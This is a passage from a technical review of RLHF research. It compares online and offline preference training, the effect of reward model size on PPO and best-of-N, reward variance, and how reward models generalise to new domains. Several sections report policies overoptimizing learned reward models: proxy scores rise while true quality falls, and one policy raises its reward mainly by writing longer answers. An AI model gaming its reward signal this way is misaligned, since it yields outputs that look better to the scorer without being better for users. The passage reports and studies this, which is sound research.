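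They also propose a second loss, which turns both sets of rewards into probabilities before comparing them. For the bread pair, the reward model's scores imply a 73% preference for starch and the policy's implicit rewards imply 62%, so the weight is the difference, 0.11. This difference can't exceed 1, which limits the effect of extreme rewards.

### A gold scorer and a learned one

To compare these choices, Sun and colleagues trained Llama 3 policies with 8 and 70 billion parameters, using a 340-billion-parameter reward model as the gold scorer. For the offline data, they generated several responses to each of 120,000 prompts with the SFT model, then paired the response the gold scorer rated highest with another chosen at random. Online training used scores from either the gold scorer or a reward model trained on the preference data. They also used the gold scorer to judge the results. The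 table gives win rates against the SFT model on new prompts from the same source as the training prompts.

| Method | Scorer | 8B | 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offline DPO | Gold | 70.5 | 81.7 |
| Offline, squared loss | Gold | 60.1 | 76.1 |
| Offline, probability loss | Gold | 70.2 | 77.1 |
| Online, squared loss (RLOO) | Gold | 77.9 | 78.5 |
| Online, probability loss | Gold | 78.6 | 85.7 |
| Online, squared loss (RLOO) | Learned | 57.3 | 52.6 |
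| Online, probability loss | Learned | 57.3 | 52.9 |

With the gold scorer, fresh samples helped both losses at both sizes. The probability loss was clearly better than RLOO at 70 billion parameters, though each figure at that size comes from one run. It was also more stable, and an RLOO run broke down partway through training. Using four responses per prompt instead of two made no significant difference to offline training.

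Repeating the procedure from the latest policy helped too. After three rounds, the 70B online policy won 93.8% of comparisons on AlpacaEval's prompts. The gap between online and offline training shrank with each round, as expected if most of the benefit comes from refreshing the samples occasionally.

The online policies in these gold-scorer runs also received far more information than the offline ones, because the gold scorer judged every new response correctly. A developer who has only a fixed set of human labels must train the scorer on them. When Sun and colleagues imposed this limit, online training barely improved on the SFT model and fell behind offline DPO by 13 points at 8 billion parameters and 29 at 70 billion. Training overoptimized the learned reward model, whose scores kept rising while the gold scores fell. With the learned scorer, the choice of loss made almost no difference.

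Sun and colleagues conclude that online training isn't necessarily better when the only resource is a set of human preferences. They recommend online training when a strong reward model or an answer checker is available, and repeated offline training when there are instead enough people to label new responses in every round.

Their result conflicts with those of Tang and colleagues and Swamy and colleagues, who both found that online training with a learned scorer beat offline training on the original labels. One difference is that the offline policies here trained on unusually suitable data, since every response came from their own SFT model. Swamy and colleagues also found no clear online advantage under that condition. Another difference is that both online losses used the size of the learned scores, whereas the earlier studies used only their order. A reward model that ranks responses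 correctly but exaggerates some differences between them would mislead only training that uses the size of the scores. Sun and colleagues didn't test a ranking loss with their learned scorer, and they leave how to train a better scorer to future work.

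## Whether a larger reward model yields a better policy

In the published tests, making the reward model larger clearly improved its ability to pick good responses but barely improved the policy that PPO trained with it. If PPO's advantage over DPO came from the reward model, a better reward model should have widened that advantage.

### Four reward models, three rankings

The main test is a 2024 study by Ivison and colleagues, who trained reward models with 13 and 70 billion parameters, starting from TÜLU 2. At each size, they trained one model on UltraFeedback alone and another on a mixture of 259,851 pairs, about four times as many. The mixture combined UltraFeedback with equal amounts of data from StackExchange, HH-RLHF and Nectar, plus two much smaller datasets. They then used each reward model to train the same 13B policy with PPO on UltraFeedback's prompts.

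They also tested the reward models directly, in two ways. One was the benchmark from *RewardBench* (2024), which checks how often a reward model scores the chosen response to a prompt higher than the rejected one. The other was best-of-16 sampling from the SFT model.

| Reward model | RewardBench score | Best-of-16 gain over SFT | PPO average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13B, UltraFeedback | 61.0 | +5.8 | 62.2 |
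| 13B, mixture | 79.8 | +7.3 | 61.6 |
| 70B, UltraFeedback | 73.6 | +10.3 | 62.8 |
| 70B, mixture | 73.9 | +9.5 | 61.8 |

(The per-benchmark scores in the paper's appendix imply gains of about 10.0 and 8.5 for the two 70B models. The order stays the same.)

The three columns rank the four reward models differently. The 13B mixture model has the best RewardBench score but produced the worst policy. The 13B UltraFeedback model came last in both direct tests but produced the second-best policy. Of the six possible pairs of reward models, the RewardBench order matches the order of the resulting PPO policies for only one, and the best-of-16 order matches it for four.

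The PPO averages span 1.2 points, and a rerun of one setup differed by 0.5, so their order is uncertain too. It is clearer that the gain from a larger reward model is smaller under PPO than under best-of-16. On UltraFeedback, going from a 13B to a 70B reward model raised the best-of-16 average by 4.2 points and the PPO average by 0.6. The two tests use different benchmarks, but this doesn't explain the smaller PPO gain, because the PPO policies differed by only about 0.75 points on the four skills that both tests cover.

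The larger reward model produced a slightly better policy in every comparison. The gain was 0.6 points with UltraFeedback, 0.2 with the mixture, and 0.9 when Ivison and colleagues repeated the UltraFeedback test on Llama 3 8B. The average gain is about 0.6 points, roughly two standard errors if each comparison has a standard error of 0.5 points, so a small benefit is more likely than none. On Llama 2, most of the gain came from GSM8K. Adding reward model training data lowered the PPO average by 0.6 points with the 13B reward model and 1.0 with the 70B.

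Part of the mismatch with RewardBench arises because the policy was already strong on safety. The mixture raised the 13B reward model's RewardBench safety score from 52.2 to 85.9 and its score on ordinary chat from 74.3 to 97.2. But the policy had scored 91.8 on the safety benchmarks before PPO, which left little room for a better reward model to improve its safety.

Best-of-16 results can also fail to predict which reward model will train the best policy. On AlpacaEval 2, the 70B mixture model had the lowest best-of-16 win rate of the four, at 19.0%, but the policy trained with it had the highest win rate, at 31.6%.

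### A weaker KL penalty for the larger models

The 70B runs also used a weaker KL penalty, 0.0325 instead of 0.05, which confounds the size comparison. In the exact solution of the PPO objective, a reward lead of 0.1 over another response multiplies a response's relative odds by $e^{0.1/\beta}$, where $\beta$ is the penalty coefficient. This factor is about 7 when $\beta$ is 0.05 and about 22 when it is 0.0325, so the policy could move considerably further in the 70B runs for the same scores.

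Ivison and colleagues connect the 70B reward model's better pilot results at the lower penalty to earlier findings that better reward models are harder to overoptimize. A separate sweep over penalties supports this explanation. As the penalty shrank, the policy's overall score dropped a lot with the 13B reward model but much less with the 70B model. The 70B model's best result also came at a weaker penalty than the 13B model's best.

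Using the same penalty for both sizes would therefore have put one at a disadvantage. Tuning it separately for each size gives a developer choosing between them a fair comparison, but the 0.6-point difference then reflects both the larger reward model and the weaker penalty it tolerates. Ivison and colleagues count that tolerance as a benefit in itself because it makes the penalty easier to tune.

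Some of the tolerance might only reflect the scale of the rewards. Their PPO didn't normalise rewards, and they note that reward models can have very different output ranges. If the 70B model's scores were spread about two-thirds as widely as the 13B model's, a penalty of 0.0325 would restrain the policy as much as 0.05 did at 13B. This could explain the difference in the best penalty, but not why the best score was higher.

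The best penalty also depends on the benchmark. AlpacaEval 2 scores were highest at the weakest penalty in the sweep, where GSM8K scores had dropped significantly.

### Overoptimization and the size of the proxy

The idea that larger reward models tolerate more optimisation goes back to a paper Gao and colleagues released in 2022 and published in 2023. They used a 6-billion-parameter "gold" reward model in place of people to label 100,000 pairs of responses, then trained proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on 90% of those pairs. They ran PPO and best-of-N against each proxy, starting from a 1.2-billion-parameter policy.

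They then looked for a formula that gives the gold score from the distance travelled, $d = \sqrt{\mathrm{KL}}$. Two simple curves fitted well:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}N}(d) = d\,(a - b\,d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(a - b \log d)$$

The coefficient $a$ describes the early improvement and $b$ how strongly overoptimization reduces it. Each method has its own pair of coefficients. Gao and colleagues chose the form of the best-of-N curve from data up to $N = 1000$, and it then predicted the results up to $N = 60{,}000$.

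For reinforcement learning, a single value of $a$ worked for every proxy size, while $b$ fell smoothly as the proxies grew. Setting the derivative to zero puts the peak at $d = e^{a/b - 1}$, with a gold score of $b\,e^{a/b-1}$. Here is an example with invented coefficients, $a = 1$ for both proxies:

| | Smaller proxy, $b = 0.5$ | Larger proxy, $b = 0.4$ |
|---|---|---|
| Gold score at a KL of 4 nats | 1.31 | 1.45 |
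| KL at the peak (nats) | 7.4 | 20.1 |
| Gold score at the peak | 1.36 | 1.79 |

The larger proxy's lead is 11% at 4 nats but 32% when training stops at each policy's peak. A larger reward model therefore helps mainly in long runs. Ivison and colleagues trained for one pass with a KL penalty, which may have kept their policies where the curves are still close.

Gao and colleagues also found that, in their setup, a KL penalty worked much like early stopping. It changed how far the policy moved from its starting point, but not the gold score at a given distance. They warn that this finding could be sensitive to the training settings. If it holds, a weaker penalty is the right choice for a larger reward model, because the gold score peaks at a greater distance.

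Their proxies covered a thousandfold range of sizes, and $b$ changed roughly with the logarithm of size. Going from 13B to 70B is a factor of 5.4, so it would change $b$ by only about a quarter as much as the full range did, even if the trend continued to models this large. The gold scorer also applies the standard the proxies learned from. Ivison and colleagues' reward models learned GPT-4's preferences, but many of their benchmarks check for correct answers, so learning those preferences better needn't raise the scores.

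With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxy reward models of every size were barely better than chance. Above that, larger ones generally improved faster with more data. In a test with two policy sizes, the 6-billion-parameter policy gained less from the same proxy than the 1.2-billion-parameter one.

### Size on an easy judging task

Swamy and colleagues (2025) ran summarisation experiments with Pythia models of 1.4, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters. Small reward models did about as well as large ones, even on best-of-N, and a reward model much larger than the policy was no better than one the same size as the policy.

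The largest reward model is 4.9 times the size of the smallest, a range close to that in the study by Ivison and colleagues, where best-of-16 clearly improved. The results may differ because the tasks do. With the larger of the two UltraFeedback models, best-of-16 scored 8.2 points higher on reasoning and 4.7 higher on coding, but only about 2 points higher on instruction following and on safety. A small model may already judge a short summary about as well as a large one.

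Sampling temperature is another possible reason. Swamy and colleagues sampled at 0.1, while Ivison and colleagues sampled at 0.7. At 0.1 the samples are near-duplicates, so choosing among them can't improve the output much, however good the scorer is. The summarisation test also covers only best-of-N, so it doesn't show how reward-model size affects a trained policy.

### An accurate scorer with too little spread

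A reward model can rank responses perfectly and still be a poor guide for PPO. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, trace this to reward variance, which measures how far apart the scores are for the responses that the policy actually writes:

$$\mathrm{Var}_{y \sim \pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\Big[\big(r(x,y) - \bar r(x)\big)^2\Big]$$

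where $\bar r(x)$ is the policy's average reward on the prompt. Suppose a policy writes a good, a fair and a poor answer a third of the time each, and almost never writes nonsense. Two reward models score them as follows:

| Response | Probability | Reward model A | Reward model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 1/3 | 0.92 | 0.90 |
| Fair | 1/3 | 0.91 | 0.30 |
| Poor | 1/3 | 0.90 | 0.40 |
| Nonsense | almost 0 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
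| Pairs ranked correctly | | 6 of 6 | 5 of 6 |
| Reward variance | | 0.00007 | 0.069 |

Model A is more accurate, but nearly its whole reward range goes to separating nonsense from everything else. If the policy has one adjustable number (a logit) per response, the gradient for a response is its probability times the gap between its reward and the average reward. For the good answer, that is 0.003 under A and 0.12 under B. Training therefore starts to favour the good answer about 37 times faster with B, the less accurate model.

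Razin and colleagues prove a version of this for language models in general. The time needed to raise the average reward by a fixed amount is at least proportional to the variance to the power of −1/3. The variances in the example differ by a factor of about 1,000, so this minimum time is about ten times longer for A.

Best-of-N avoids this problem because it uses only the order of the scores, so with model A it always keeps the best response available. This is one way a reward model can do very well at best-of-16 but add little in PPO.

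The experiments trained a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia policy with RLOO instead of PPO and used a gold scorer to measure true quality. One reward model kept the gold scorer's ranking of responses but compressed its scores into a narrower range. Although this model was perfectly accurate, training with it raised true quality much more slowly than training with ordinary reward models that ranked only 59 to 66% of the policy's own response pairs correctly. In the first couple of epochs, training with one of those ordinary models even beat training with the gold scorer directly. Its gains levelled off sooner with longer training, so accuracy still mattered.

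After one epoch, the gain in true quality had a correlation of 0.83 with reward variance, −0.28 with accuracy on the policy's own responses, and 0.94 with an average of the two. These figures come from only a few reward models, including the squeezed one, so the negative sign means little.

High reward variance alone isn't enough either. Among four public reward models, the one with the lowest RewardBench score had the highest variance for every policy tested, and the rewards it assigned rose the most during training. The true quality of the responses didn't rise to match, because the model was too inaccurate. The best of the four reward models also depended on the starting policy.

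It isn't known whether Ivison and colleagues' 70B reward models gave less varied scores than their 13B ones, so this remains a possible explanation for their result. Their PPO rescaled the advantages in each batch, which should offset a small overall spread in scores but wouldn't help much if scores varied widely between prompts and hardly at all between responses to the same prompt.

### Benchmark scores and PPO results

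*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) provides the largest comparison of reward-model quality with PPO results. The benchmark is a harder successor to RewardBench with new prompts, and most questions have one correct response among four. Across 113 reward models, benchmark scores correlated at 0.87 with best-of-16 performance.

They then ran PPO with 17 reward models on Tulu 3 8B SFT, which averaged 54.1 before PPO. All 17 have 8 billion parameters, so the test is about reward model quality, not size.

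| Reward models | Number | RewardBench 2 | Best-of-16 | PPO average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From the policy's model family, familiar prompts | 9 | 49.8–68.7 | 48.0–53.8 | 59.5–60.7 |
| The same, but deliberately bad | 3 | 6.1–42.0 | 20.8–49.8 | 38.0–56.4 |
| From Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 3 | 69.4–72.9 | 54.7–56.4 | 54.5–56.4 |
| From the policy's model family, trained on other prompts | 2 | 65.6–66.7 | 49.2–50.0 | 57.0–58.5 |

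The nine models in the first row span 19 points on the benchmark, with no visible effect on PPO. The correlation between their benchmark scores and PPO averages is about −0.3, which is indistinguishable from zero with so few models. The PPO averages have a standard deviation of 0.4, about what reruns of a single setup might produce.

The third row is more surprising because its reward models were the best of all at best-of-16, yet the one with the highest benchmark score left the policy at 54.5, barely above its starting point. Malik and colleagues attribute this to a difference in lineage. The reward models started from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and the policy from Tulu 3, which were fine-tuned separately from the same base model. Lowering the KL penalty to 0.0325 didn't remove the gap. They recommend applying a high-scoring reward model's training recipe to one's own model instead of simply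 downloading that reward model.

Other benchmarks showed the same pattern. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) reported that, among the top reward models, higher scores on the original RewardBench correlated with worse results after reinforcement learning.

Malik and colleagues tested their 70B reward models on the benchmark but didn't use them for PPO. With the same model family and training data, the best 70B models scored 2.7 to 4.0 points higher than the best 8B ones. That gap is much smaller than the 19-point gap that made no difference in the first row. If a larger reward model helps PPO, it is probably because of something benchmark accuracy doesn't capture, such as resistance to overoptimization.

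A difference in starting checkpoints might also hide some of the benefit of size. Ivison and colleagues' 13B reward models started from the same checkpoint as the policy, while the 70B ones started from a larger model that had gone through the same fine-tuning. Any harm from this mismatch between reward model and policy would have affected only the 70B models.

### Size and the need for a reward model

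Going from a 13B to a 70B reward model tests what the extra size adds, not what PPO would lose without a reward model, because the 13B model could already supply nearly all of the benefit. Based on Swamy and colleagues' explanation of PPO's advantage, we would expect this on tasks where good responses are easy to recognise. A small reward model is enough for those tasks, and the whole advantage could still come from having one.

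The effect of reward model size also looks less like a null result when compared with PPO's lead over DPO. On UltraFeedback, that lead was 1.2 points with the 13B reward model and 1.8 with the 70B one. If the difference is real, the larger model increased the lead by half. But the extra gain could come from the 70B model's pretraining, so it wouldn't show that PPO's advantage comes from using a separate reward model.

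The evidence does count against the simpler idea that PPO's advantage grows with the reward model's accuracy. The mixture improved the 13B reward model in both direct tests, yet PPO's lead over DPO fell to 0.6 points. In tests by Malik and colleagues, PPO with the nine well-matched reward models averaged 60.1, slightly below the 60.3 that DPO reached on the Tulu 3 preference data. The PPO scores came from the best checkpoints from several settings, which should have favoured PPO.

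Deliberately bad reward models did a lot of damage, however, and the worst of the three lowered the policy's score from 54.1 to 38.0. Reward model quality therefore matters a great deal up to some level and very little above it, at least on broad averages. That level is probably higher for tasks that are harder to judge, which would fit with the 70B model's clearest benefit in PPO being on maths.

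## Whether a larger reward model helps outside its training domain

Larger reward models rank responses from unfamiliar domains more accurately, mainly on questions with right answers. There is much less evidence that they train better policies in those domains, and most of it concerns maths. A reward model can be outside its domain in two ways. The policy may train on prompts unlike those in the preference data, or the benchmark may test a skill that the preference data barely covered.

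### Better at grade-school maths, little change elsewhere

Ivison and colleagues tested both cases in 2024 with their four reward models, which have 13 or 70 billion parameters and were trained on UltraFeedback alone or on the larger mixture. The table gives the 13B policy's GSM8K accuracy in percent, which was 46.0 before preference training.

| Reward model | Best-of-16 | PPO, UltraFeedback prompts | PPO, mixed prompts |
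|---|---|---|---|
| 13B, UltraFeedback | 60.5 | 53.0 | 54.5 |
| 13B, mixture | 60.5 | 51.0 | 50.5 |
| 70B, UltraFeedback | 67.0 | 58.0 | 56.5 |
| 70B, mixture | 67.5 | 51.5 | 52.0 |

On UltraFeedback's own prompts, the 70B UltraFeedback reward model brought the policy to 58.0, five points above the 13B one. Other skills hardly changed, and the gain was narrow even within reasoning. The reasoning score averages GSM8K and BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of varied reasoning puzzles, and the published averages imply that the policy lost about a point on the puzzles. PPO didn't improve the policy on these puzzles even though the 70B model was good at scoring answers to them, with best-of-16 reaching 59.9 compared with 50.0 for the 13B model.

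Similarly, the 70B mixture model picked GSM8K answers as well as the 70B UltraFeedback model did, but PPO with it reached only 51.5. Its training data even included 6,949 pairs of right and wrong maths solutions from the PRM800K dataset.

The GSM8K scores are noisier than they look. All those in the table are multiples of 0.5, which suggests that the test used 200 questions instead of the full 1,319. If so, the lead of 58.0 over 53.0 amounts to ten questions, and the difference between two such scores has a standard error of up to 5 points.

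### Training on maths prompts

PPO needs no labels for its training prompts, so a developer can aim it at a skill just by choosing prompts. DPO would need new preference pairs. To test this, Ivison and colleagues trained policies with each reward model on three sets of 20,000 prompts:

- random prompts from UltraFeedback
- maths prompts "mined" from UltraFeedback and two collections of real chatbot conversations, with TÜLU 2 70B deciding which prompts counted as maths
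- problems from GSM8K's training set

On the GSM8K problems, both 70B reward models gave large gains. The best policy's score rose from 46 to 62, which would be 32 more correct answers out of 200, well beyond the noise. The 13B UltraFeedback model did worse on both maths sets than on UltraFeedback prompts. The 13B mixture and 70B UltraFeedback models also made poor use of the mined maths prompts.

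Ivison and colleagues suggest that weaker reward models generalise poorly to unseen prompts. That is plausible for the 13B UltraFeedback model, but it doesn't explain why the 70B UltraFeedback model did well on GSM8K problems and badly on mined maths prompts. Some of the mined prompts came from UltraFeedback, so they should have been at least as familiar to the model as GSM8K's. A likelier reason is that GSM8K's training problems closely resemble its test problems, while people ask chatbots about many kinds of maths.

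A larger reward model seems to help most when the training prompts match the test. The gains from matched prompts are better evidence that size helps than the five-point gain on UltraFeedback prompts, because they are larger and the matched prompts target the skill being tested.

### Mixing in maths and code

Extra maths and code prompts didn't help a general-purpose policy. Ivison and colleagues added 20,000 mined prompts of each kind to the UltraFeedback prompts and sampled 60,908 from the combined set, so roughly 40% of the prompts were additions. The overall average fell with all four reward models, by 0.3 to 0.7 points. Each drop is within the noise, but four in the same direction suggest a small real loss. Averaged across the reward models, GSM8K scores didn't change and coding scores fell by 0.8 points. Ivison and colleagues think UltraFeedback was already varied enough, and that the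 additions left less training for other tasks.

Llama 3 8B did much worse with the mixed prompts:

| Llama 3 8B policy | Reasoning | Coding | Truthfulness | Overall average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 58.6 | 56.4 | 59.2 | 61.3 |
| DPO | 56.2 | 55.6 | 71.4 | 64.1 |
| PPO, 8B reward model | 57.0 | 55.9 | 69.6 | 64.9 |
| PPO, 70B reward model | 60.8 | 55.0 | 72.8 | 65.8 |
| PPO, 70B reward model, mixed prompts | 40.6 | 48.2 | 62.4 | 58.9 |

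With UltraFeedback prompts, the larger reward model again improved reasoning, by 3.8 points. With mixed prompts, reasoning fell by 20 points and the overall average dropped below the SFT model's. Ivison and colleagues say only that the mixed prompts didn't improve performance, which badly understates the drop. The same change lowered the Llama 2 policy's score by only 0.4 points, so unfamiliar prompts alone can't be the cause. The drop may have come from one failed run, but only a repeat could show that.

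### Size, data and the value model

The best-of-16 results most clearly separate the effect of reward model size from that of training data. Increasing the reward model from 13B to 70B added 6.5 or 7.0 points on GSM8K, depending on the training data, while switching from UltraFeedback to the mixture added at most half a point. Much of the benefit of size probably comes from the larger model's pretraining.

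The PPO runs isolate the effect of better reward scores less well, because the 70B runs also used a weaker KL penalty and probably a larger value model. Ivison and colleagues start PPO's value model from the reward model, so a 70B reward model would normally mean a 70B value model. A better value model assigns credit to individual tokens more accurately, which could matter a lot for step-by-step maths. Some of the five-point gain may therefore come from the value model rather than from better reward scores.

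It is also doubtful that maths was unseen. Of the 63,967 prompts in *UltraFeedback* (Cui, Yuan and colleagues, 2023), 3,000 came from the chain-of-thought part of FLAN, a large collection of language tasks. That part includes maths word problems, according to *Orca* (2023), which used the same collection. *The Flan Collection* (2023) names GSM8K as one of its chain-of-thought evaluation sets, but that doesn't establish whether GSM8K problems got into UltraFeedback.

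Cui and colleagues checked UltraFeedback for overlap with only three other datasets and removed 48 examples. They advise anyone using it to check for overlap with their own benchmarks. The UltraFeedback reward models were therefore trained on a little maths, and the mixture models' training data also included maths.

### Which preferences improve with scale

Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025), from Alibaba's Qwen team, tested transfer more broadly in *WorldPM*. They trained reward models with 1.5, 7 and 72 billion parameters on about 15 million pairs of StackExchange answers, using readers' votes as labels, and then measured the Bradley-Terry loss on twelve test sets from other sources.

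| Kind of test | What the reward model must do | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial | Spot planted errors and well-written but irrelevant answers | Loss fell steadily with more data at every size |
| Objective | Pick the correct answer in maths, code, science or instruction following | 1.5B failed to generalise on any test, 7B improved weakly on two, 72B improved on all six |
| Subjective | Predict the choices of people or GPT-4 | More data didn't help, and 7B and 72B were about equal |

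On two of the harder objective tests, the 7B model got worse with more data. Model size therefore determined whether the model could learn anything useful for those tests from StackExchange votes.

Style partly explains the flat subjective results. Larger models relied less on length and formatting, which influence the choices of both crowdworkers and GPT-4. After an adjustment for style, the 72B model beat the 7B one on the human-labelled tests but remained slightly behind on GPT-4's labels. This may help explain why Ivison and colleagues saw so little change outside maths, since GPT-4 labelled their preference data and judged some of their benchmarks.

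StackExchange has maths and programming boards, so the objective tests weren't entirely outside the training domain either. But preferences transferred surprisingly well between subjects, and the choice of forum mattered more than the choice of subject. A 7B model trained only on the maths board scored 83.3 on RewardBench, compared with 84.4 for one trained on the whole site. Models trained on the same number of pairs from Reddit and Quora scored 77.0 and 69.0, respectively.

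### Ten times the size or eight times the data

Wang and colleagues also trained reward models on about 100,000 UltraFeedback pairs without the StackExchange stage, which is close to the setup of Ivison and colleagues. These are averages of their style-adjusted accuracies, in percent:

| Tests | 7B | 72B | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subjective (3) | 79.7 | 80.9 | +1.2 |
| Objective (8) | 68.1 | 72.2 | +4.1 |
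| Adversarial (3) | 79.8 | 84.0 | +4.2 |
| Safety (4) | 89.2 | 90.0 | +0.8 |

Size again helped most on tests with definite right or wrong answers, but the two maths tests improved by only 1.0 and 1.6 points, while two code tests improved by 5.3 and 8.1. The large maths gain on Llama 2 is therefore not a general pattern. How much a test improves probably depends on what the smaller model can already do.

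More data could make up for a smaller reward model. A 7B model trained on a different set of about 800,000 pairs averaged 72.4 on the objective tests, level with the 72B model trained on UltraFeedback. Size still helped, since a 72B model trained on the larger set reached 78.1. The larger set may also have covered more of the tested skills, in which case the 7B model had to generalise less.

Later reward models show the same pattern. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) introduced a series of models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, in which even the 1.7B model beat a 70B one on all but two benchmarks. *Patterning in Practice* (2026) lists the series' scores on RM-Bench, which covers chat, code, maths and safety. Among the models built on Qwen3, the average rose from 74.4 at 0.6B to 82.6 at 8B. Nearly all of the gain came from normal and hard comparisons, and in the hard ones the wrong answer has the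 more attractive style. An 8B model built on Llama 3.1 scored 92.8, while Nemotron-340B-Reward, an older and far larger model, scored only 69.5. However, the series' training data are so broad that these skills may no longer be outside the training domain.

### New responses and new subjects

*Divergent Paths* (2026) tested a learned scorer that predicts whether an AI agent's attempt at a task will succeed. The scorer generalized better to unfamiliar models than to unfamiliar benchmarks. On attempts by a model absent from the training data, its chance of ranking a successful attempt above a failed one rose from 0.795 to 0.835 when the training data came from two other models instead of one, close to the 0.86 for familiar models. On unfamiliar benchmarks, the scorer did no better than an untrained one, however many other benchmarks its training data covered.

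In *RM-OPD* (2026), training a reward model on three specialist domains raised its accuracy on ordinary chat only slightly, from 59.4% to 61.0%.

*Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation* (2026) gives a theoretical reason to expect limits on how much a larger reward model helps. In its error bound, the harm from unfamiliar responses depends on how well the reward model fits its training data and how well those data cover what the policy writes. Extra parameters can improve the fit, but better coverage requires preference pairs closer to the policy's own responses.

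### From better rankings to better policies

None of these ranking results come from training policies with reward models of different sizes. Nvidia's *Nemotron-Cascade* (Wang, Lee and colleagues, 2025) trained reward models with 7, 14, 32 and 72 billion parameters on the same 82,000 pairs, and used each to train a 7B reasoning model with GRPO. Its recipe takes prompts from the reward model's own data and leaves out maths and competitive programming.

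The 72B reward model gave the best chat results, especially after an adjustment for style. With the 7B reward model, the policy raised its reward mainly by writing longer answers. On AIME 2025, a set of difficult maths problems, accuracy was about 3% higher with the 72B reward model than with the 7B one. This is modest evidence that the larger model helps with maths, because changing only the stabilising measures moved the AIME score between 51.2% and 53.2% with the 7B reward model. On code the difference was within 1%. Ivison and colleagues found a similar result with older models and a different algorithm.

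The maths gain may have little to do with how well the reward model judges maths. It scores only the final answer, not the reasoning before it. Wang, Lee and colleagues found that this stage made responses less repetitive and verbose, and improved maths performance even without maths prompts. A larger reward model could help simply because it is less likely to overrate long answers.

Unfamiliar prompts often made training unstable or caused it to collapse, which fits the trouble Ivison and colleagues had with mined prompts. Larger reward models were more reliable on unfamiliar responses. With the 7B reward model, training collapsed after 350 steps, or after 950 with extra stabilising measures. With the 72B reward model, training was stable without those measures, although that test used a different policy.

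The StackExchange pretraining from *WorldPM* gave no lasting advantage here. A 72B reward model that started from it learned faster at first, but its final RewardBench score was 94.1, compared with 95.2 for an ordinary 72B model.

### Answer checkers instead of reward models

For maths and much of code, developers now often check answers directly instead of relying on a reward model. Nvidia's team found that leaving maths prompts in the reward-model stage lowered the AIME 2025 score by about 2%. They instead train on maths in a later stage with a rule-based answer checker, and on code by running the programs. Someone who wanted a higher GSM8K score today would probably check answers directly before using a 70B reward model.

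*Breaking Barriers* (2025) checked a sample of 100 training examples by hand and found that the checkers' rewards were right 94% of the time for maths and 99% for code. Even with an accurate checker, the policy's new skills may not transfer to other domains. The same study compared policies of different sizes trained with checkable rewards and found no clear tendency for larger ones to do better in new domains.

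Learned scorers remain useful for code when running tests is slow or impossible. To train models to repair software, Wang, Lee and colleagues had a 72B language model score how closely each repair matched a human-written one. *CodeScaler* (2026) trained a reward model to judge whether programs work. Using it to pick the best of eight programs raised the success rate in all five programming languages tested, by 1.2 to 8.0 points. *Themis* (2026) found that 8B reward models trained on Python transferred best to other dynamically typed languages, while those trained on Java transferred best to statically typed ones. Training on all the languages worked better than training on Python or Java alone.
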